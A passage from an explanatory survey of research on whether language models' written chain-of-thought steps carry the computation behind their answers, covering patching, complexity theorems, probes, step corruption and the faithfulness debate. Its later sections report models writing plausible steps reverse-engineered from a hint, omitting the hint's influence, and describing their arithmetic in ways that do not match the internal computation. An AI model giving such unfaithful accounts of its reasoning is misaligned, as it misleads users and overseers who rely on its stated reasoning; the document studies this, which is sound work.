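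They checked this by copying activations from a problem with the answer 5 + 3 = 8 into one with the answer 11 − 7 = 4. At layers 13 and 14, the patch made the answer 18 more likely, which is the result of applying the first problem's addition to the second problem's numbers (11 + 7). From layer 15 on, the answer 18 became less likely again and 8 replaced it, and by layer 18 the patch carried the first problem's finished answer. A patch from a problem with the answer x − y could likewise make the model calculate 5 − 3 instead of 5 + 3.

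This design gets around the objection that a patch may only contain the answer, because a transferred operation and a transferred answer lead to different numbers. Neither of the group's runs contained written steps, but the same idea would work with a step-by-step source. Suppose the source is a step-by-step solution of the parked-cars problem (3 + 2 = 5), and the target is the lollipop problem with "The answer is" already in place, so that the model has no room to start writing steps:

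| The patched model answers | What the patch probably carried |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing that changed the calculation |
| 32, from 20 + 12 | The operation |
| 1, from 3 − 2 | The numbers |
| 5 | The finished answer, or both the operation and the numbers |

Repeating the patch for each written token would show when in the solution the vector stops carrying the operation and starts carrying the result. The model must be able to do the subtraction directly, because otherwise a wrong answer could come from its arithmetic rather than from the patch.

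## Testing whether the written steps hold results that the answer depends on

Patching tests what a vector from a step-by-step run can do when it is copied into another run. It does not show whether the final answer in an ordinary step-by-step run depends on the intermediate results the model has written, as the computation-and-memory account claims. For some problems, there is a mathematical argument that the answer must depend on them.

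### Serial operations in a fixed stack of layers

Suppose someone rearranges five cups many times, and a model has to say where each cup ends up. Each move acts on the result of the one before, and the model has a fixed number of layers to work through all the moves before it has to produce a token. Combining the moves in pairs, and then combining the pairs, takes fewer layers than applying the moves one at a time, but the number of layers needed still grows with the number of moves.

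Writing down the arrangement after each move removes this limit, because each written token goes back in at the first layer.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve a problem using $T(n)$ gates for inputs of length $n$, where $T(n)$ grows no faster than some power of $n$. Then transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve it too, by writing a number of tokens proportional to $T(n)$:

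$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1].$$

The left side is the set of problems that circuits of about $T(n)$ gates can solve. On the right, $T(n)$ is the number of written tokens, $\log n$ is the length of the residual-stream vector, and 1 stands for a constant number of bits per number.

The proof constructs a transformer that writes one token per gate. To evaluate "b and not a" for a = 0 and b = 1, it writes 1 for "not a" and then 1 for the whole expression. At each token, the position embedding specifies the next gate and its inputs, attention fetches the values of those inputs, and the feed-forward part applies the gate.

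A very short chain adds little to what a transformer can compute. For an input of 1,024 tokens, ten yes-or-no steps allow only 1,024 different chains, and a circuit of fixed depth can check them all in parallel. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a model stays within TC⁰, the class that also limits filler tokens, if its chain grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, also found that logarithmic chains add little and that chains as long as the input add more.

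The theorem requires feedback to the first layer, but the feedback doesn't have to be text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares models that write out steps with models that feed whole vectors back. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions in three rounds. A chain of thought needs a step for each addition, while a model that feeds vectors back can do all the additions in a round at once.

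Li and colleagues prove only that suitable transformers exist. They choose the weights themselves, store the circuit in the position embeddings and allow a different transformer for each input length. The proof does not imply that training would find such weights, or that a model trained on ordinary text uses its steps in this way. For log-precision models, the claim that steps are *necessary* for problems like the cups also depends on the widely believed but unproven assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹.

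### Erasing the steps from trained models

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that applies to every transformer, regardless of its training. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that fixed-depth circuits can reach. If an experimenter replaces the written steps with filler, or with anything else that doesn't depend on their content, accuracy can't exceed this ceiling.

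The main test resembles the cups problem. The model must find the combined effect of a list of rearrangements from A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For long lists, the ceiling is close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Small transformers that had learned to write each running result were always right on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the steps were replaced, their accuracy was between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models that wrote only every second result did no better than guessing.

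The group also trained models to output the running result at every position without feeding it back in as input. These models got as much training signal as models that write out steps, so any remaining difference comes from the feedback. A model with two layers tracked about 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110.

These numbers are surprisingly high. GSM8K problems take two to eight operations, and LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a lack of depth alone can't explain why it needs written steps for them. More likely, the model never learned during training to chain those operations in one pass.

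Results from larger models support this explanation. When He, Fan and colleagues described the same task in words, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of problems with four rearrangements using its written steps. Without steps, no Qwen3 model exceeded 3%. The models evidently depended on their steps, but the theorem doesn't explain why, because they did equally badly without steps on a task that amounts to adding numbers modulo 60, where the ceiling is 100%.

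On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, the ceiling is unknown. Replacing the steps with filler cost four reasoning models 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and cost Qwen3-32B 82 points on the 2024 AIME problems. Much of this loss may come from removing the sentence that states the answer. When the experimenters kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME, accuracy closely followed how often that part already contained the answer:

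| Share of the reasoning kept | Accuracy | Answer already stated |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, which is also consistent with the model just locating the sentence that contains the answer. So these experiments show that the answer depends on the text, but they can't show which intermediate results the model needed to reach it.

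### Looking up two facts in a row

Two-hop questions show what can go wrong when an intermediate result stays inside the model. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that he was married to Yoko Ono. For *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 such questions and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut, for instance from "The spouse of the performer is" alone.

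To find where each name appears, the researchers copied residual-stream vectors into another prompt that makes the model describe what a vector represents. They looked for Lennon at the last token of "Imagine" and for Ono at the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer where each name first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly and for those it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

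| Model (layers) | First name: right / wrong | Second name: right / wrong | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 62% |

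In every model, the first name appeared in earlier layers than the second. Biran and colleagues suggest that the first name sometimes appears too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact the model needs next. The timing only partly supports this, since the first name appeared later in failures than in successes for four of the six models.

They tested the idea by taking a vector from a later layer and putting it back into an earlier layer at the same position, so the model could use its early layers again. The last column shows how often this "back-patching" produced the right answer at the last token. They counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs, so some repairs may be due to chance. But in LLaMA 2 13B, patches at this token worked best from late layers into early ones, as the explanation predicts.

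Writing "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" has much the same effect as a back-patch. The name enters the first layer as a token, so the model can use all its layers to look up Lennon's spouse. But the vector copied in a back-patch can carry more than the name, including partial or competing answers that are lost when the model writes a single word.

### Neurons that keep track of a state

If the steps work as memory, a written result should determine what the model computes next. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small GPT-2-like models trained on A₅ and two easier tasks of the same kind. The model reads the moves $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and writes the states $q_1, q_2, \dots$ one at a time. It needs only $m_i$ and the previous state $q_{i-1}$ to write $q_i$.

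Activation patching pointed mainly to feed-forward layers. The first one prepares the move, and the last few produce the new state. The final layer alone supplies 72% of the increase in the right token's score. With 60 moves and 60 states, exactly 60 combinations of move and current state lead to each new state. Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of the final layer's neurons to a particular state, meaning that each of these neurons was active mostly on the combinations that produce that state.

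They then compared the sets of active neurons, $N_p$ and $N_{p'}$, for pairs of prompts:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}, \qquad \text{distinction} = 1 - \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}.$$

Compression is the fraction of activated neurons shared by two prompts that lead to the same state, and distinction is the fraction not shared by two prompts that lead to different states. If two prompts for one state each activate ten neurons and share nine, compression is 9/11, or 0.82. If two prompts for different states each activate ten and share one, distinction is 18/19, or 0.95. Both averages were close to 1 at every step. The model therefore treats different prompts alike once they lead to the same state, as an ideal state-tracking machine would.

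High scores are less surprising in the last layers than elsewhere, because the state is also the next token and neurons just before the output have to promote that token. The measures can't distinguish a neuron that represents the state from one that helps output the state's token.

Changing the written states tests memory more directly. False states further back hardly affected the next prediction, but when the most recent state was false, accuracy fell to 1.7%. This agrees with the iteration heads described earlier, where the latest result is already at the current token. However, guessing among 60 states would also give 1.7% accuracy. A model that always calculated from the false state would never be right, because in these tasks the same move applied to two different states always gives different results. Counting how often the model wrote the state that follows from the false one would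 help show whether it was calculating from that state or guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on solutions with false states. Its accuracy after a false state rose to 89.6%, and a probe could read the *true* previous state from its activations until the last layer. The model had learned to recover the true state from elsewhere. Text from the internet also contains mistakes, so a language model may have learned to do the same. A model that ignores an error inserted by an experimenter may therefore still use correct steps.

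Even a good state-tracking circuit can fail outside its training range. After training on lists of up to 20 moves, the model wrote every state correctly for 99% of 20-move lists, but for only 24% of 24-move lists and none of the 30-move lists.

### When the answer becomes readable

If a model works out its answer during the written steps, it shouldn't already have the answer at the end of the question. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) uses probes to look for when answers form in short arithmetic problems. For example, a problem might define A as 1 + B and B as 2 + 3, then ask for A. One probe tests whether the value of B can be read at each token, and another does the same for A.

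Results that needed a single operation tended to be readable before the model started writing. Those that depended on other results generally became readable only while the model was writing the steps. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, the 2026 version of their paper, Kudo and colleagues conclude from the probes and from activation patching that the model does the calculations needed for an answer as it writes.

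A probe may detect an early result that the model doesn't use and calculates again later, or it may miss a result that the model stores in a form the probe can't read.

Probes at the steps themselves are less informative, because a number has to be readable just before the model writes it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes at the equals sign of each written calculation predicted the next number with about 92% accuracy. But that accuracy rose sharply between layers 15 and 20, which suggests that the model computes the result at the equals sign rather than only copying a number it worked out much earlier.

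Other probes can predict something about the answer before the model writes its first step. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the options, such as a remark that an expert favours it. They excluded runs whose reasoning mentioned the hint. In some of the remaining runs, the hint made the model switch to the hinted option. A probe that used only the activations at the end of the prompt predicted these switches about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole written reasoning.

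The probe predicts whether the model will switch its answer to match a hint, not which answer the model represents internally. It might be detecting uncertainty, since a model is more likely to switch when it is uncertain. To test this, one could train the same probe on the question without the hint. If it predicted the switches equally well, it would be measuring uncertainty.

Another of their probes predicted *which option* the hint favoured. It did well at the beginning of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and recovered towards the end. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, it was over 86% accurate at the end, even in runs where the model didn't follow the hint. Finding the hint in the activations therefore doesn't show that it determined the answer.

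### Corrupting one step at a time

To find out which steps matter, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and measured the model's confidence in the right answer. Their logit difference (LD) is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any other token, divided by the typical spread of the model's scores. The measure is the percentage lost:

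$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100.$$

If damaging the steps lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, the normalised logit difference decay (NLDD) is 75. If the difference rises from 4 to 6, the NLDD is −50, so the model is more confident with the damaged steps than with the intact ones. Ye and colleagues call the step with the highest average NLDD the reasoning horizon and argue that later steps add little.

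| Model | GSM8K: NLDD | GSM8K: horizon | Logic puzzles: NLDD | Logic puzzles: horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | step 6 of 8 | 20.6 | step 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | step 5 of 8 | 84.3 | step 16 of 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | step 6 of 8 | −52.5 | step 11 of 16 |

Damaging the steps greatly reduced confidence on GSM8K, which supports the memory account. The evidence for a general horizon at 70% to 85% of the solution is much weaker. The paper's text puts the GSM8K horizon at step 5 of 6, but its table lists eight steps, which would place it at 63% to 75%. On the logic puzzles, two of the three models reached their highest value at the last step, so no later steps could be unnecessary.

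Solutions also differ in length. Only the longest GSM8K solutions have a seventh or eighth step, so averages at those steps come from a different set of problems than averages at earlier steps. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that, because the later text is deleted, a low value at a step could mean either that the step is unimportant or that the steps before it were already enough. They suggest that developers could cut solutions at the horizon. Cutting intact solutions there and measuring accuracy would test this directly.

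For multi-digit answers, the measure covers only the first token. One of the group's sample errors changes 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the first token of both 30 and 32 is 3, so the score could miss a switch between them.

Gemma's negative value is the clearest sign that written steps can interfere with the answer. The model solved 99% of the logic puzzles, and its confidence rose by about half when one step was wrong and the rest were missing. Ye and colleagues infer that the model already had the answer and that the steps distracted it. The way they altered the steps might also have raised its confidence. They changed sentences such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the right answer in their printed example is "False". The added "No" could make "False" more likely even if the model did no reasoning. Separate results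 for "True" and "False" answers would show whether this happened.

Some steps in longer solutions may have no effect on the answer. In a LessWrong post, Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe changing the numbers before a passage where a model checks its own work, then asking for the answer again. In one example, the model wrote a correct check but didn't use it and gave a wrong answer. In another, it used the check and answered correctly. The researchers call unused steps "decorative". Both examples contained a correct check, so reading the text wouldn't have shown which one the model used.

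### Calculation, invention and working backwards

Researchers at Anthropic traced similar differences inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs. Such a graph shows, for one prompt, which learned features strengthened or weakened later features and how these led to the next token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues compared three solutions that look alike on the page:

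| Problem | Written step | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplication with an easy square root | The correct root | The model calculated the root |
| A multiplication with the cosine of a large number | A value for the cosine | No sign of a calculation |
| The cosine problem, with a hint that the answer is 4 | A cosine of 0.8 | The model worked backwards from the hint, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |

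The last two problems need the same cosine, which the model couldn't compute internally. It wrote a plausible step anyway, and the hint determined the content of that step. These are three selected examples from one model, and the graphs come from a simplified copy of it, so we can't infer how common each case is.

### How the task and the model change the result

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used problems of very different difficulty. A model needs its written steps most when it can't get the answer without them, which fits the contrast Kudo and colleagues found between single-operation results and more complex ones. Hints changed answers most often on commonsense questions and least often on algebra problems, where the model can compare the hint with its own calculation. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that models usually kept their original answer on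 the algebra problems.

Larger models can do more without written steps, but they still benefit from them. When He, Fan and colleagues erased the steps, the models they tested still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model did best. Erasing the steps lowered scores by about the same amount at every size, because the larger models also solved more problems with the steps.

Difficulty can't fully explain how much a model relies on its written steps. Llama and DeepSeek-Coder both solved all the logic puzzles, yet damaging the steps reduced DeepSeek-Coder's confidence four times as much as Llama's. Training is one possible reason, since Zhang and colleagues changed how strongly their model relied on its latest step just by including errors in the training data.

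The lollipop problem alone is therefore a poor test of memory, because a model that ignores a changed result may have done the subtraction using the numbers in the question. A fairer test would use problems with one to eight dependent operations and first record which ones the model solves without written steps. The experimenter would then change one intermediate result and let the model continue. If the written steps serve as memory, the model's answer should follow from the changed number on problems it can't solve without them. On the other problems, either the original answer or the changed one would be consistent with the steps serving as memory.

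### The dispute over faithfulness

Even if the answer depends on the steps, the steps may be a poor explanation of how the model reached it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the steps must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. A model can meet these conditions without writing out every internal operation.

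Much of the evidence Barez and colleagues cite concerns causes that the written steps leave out. In tests with hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In other solutions, the model corrects an error without comment, such as writing that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16 and then using the correct value, 13, to calculate the perimeter. They also cite Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate with other addition features, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. That example is less relevant to chain-of-thought prompting because the model gave its description after the answer, so the answer couldn't have depended on it.

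Some researchers worry that others in the field trust written steps too much. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers, and it labeled 217 as relying on the steps as an account of the model's reasoning. Among medical papers, it labeled 14 of 35 this way.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava replied to an earlier version. They argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily false, since any short text has to leave out most of what happens in a network. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the solutions labeled unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures. With a larger token budget, models also mentioned the hint far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer through the steps, by leading the model to write different ones.

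This last result is a strong objection to using hints as the only test, but it doesn't show that the written steps fully explain the answer. Someone who reads a solution to find out why the model chose option B needs to know about the hint. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can make the problem look worse than it is, and they still recommend written steps for communication and monitoring, with further checks. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be complete to count as faithful.

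To explain why chain-of-thought prompting raises accuracy, an account must show that the answer depends on the written results, even if the steps leave out part of how the model reached them. The answer can depend on those results even when a hint produced them. In the cosine problem, an experimenter could change the written 0.8 to 0.6 and let the model finish the multiplication by 5. An answer of 3 would mean that the model used the written number, even though it had invented the original 0.8 to fit the hint. If the model still answered 4, that would mean it had taken the answer from the hint instead of the written step.
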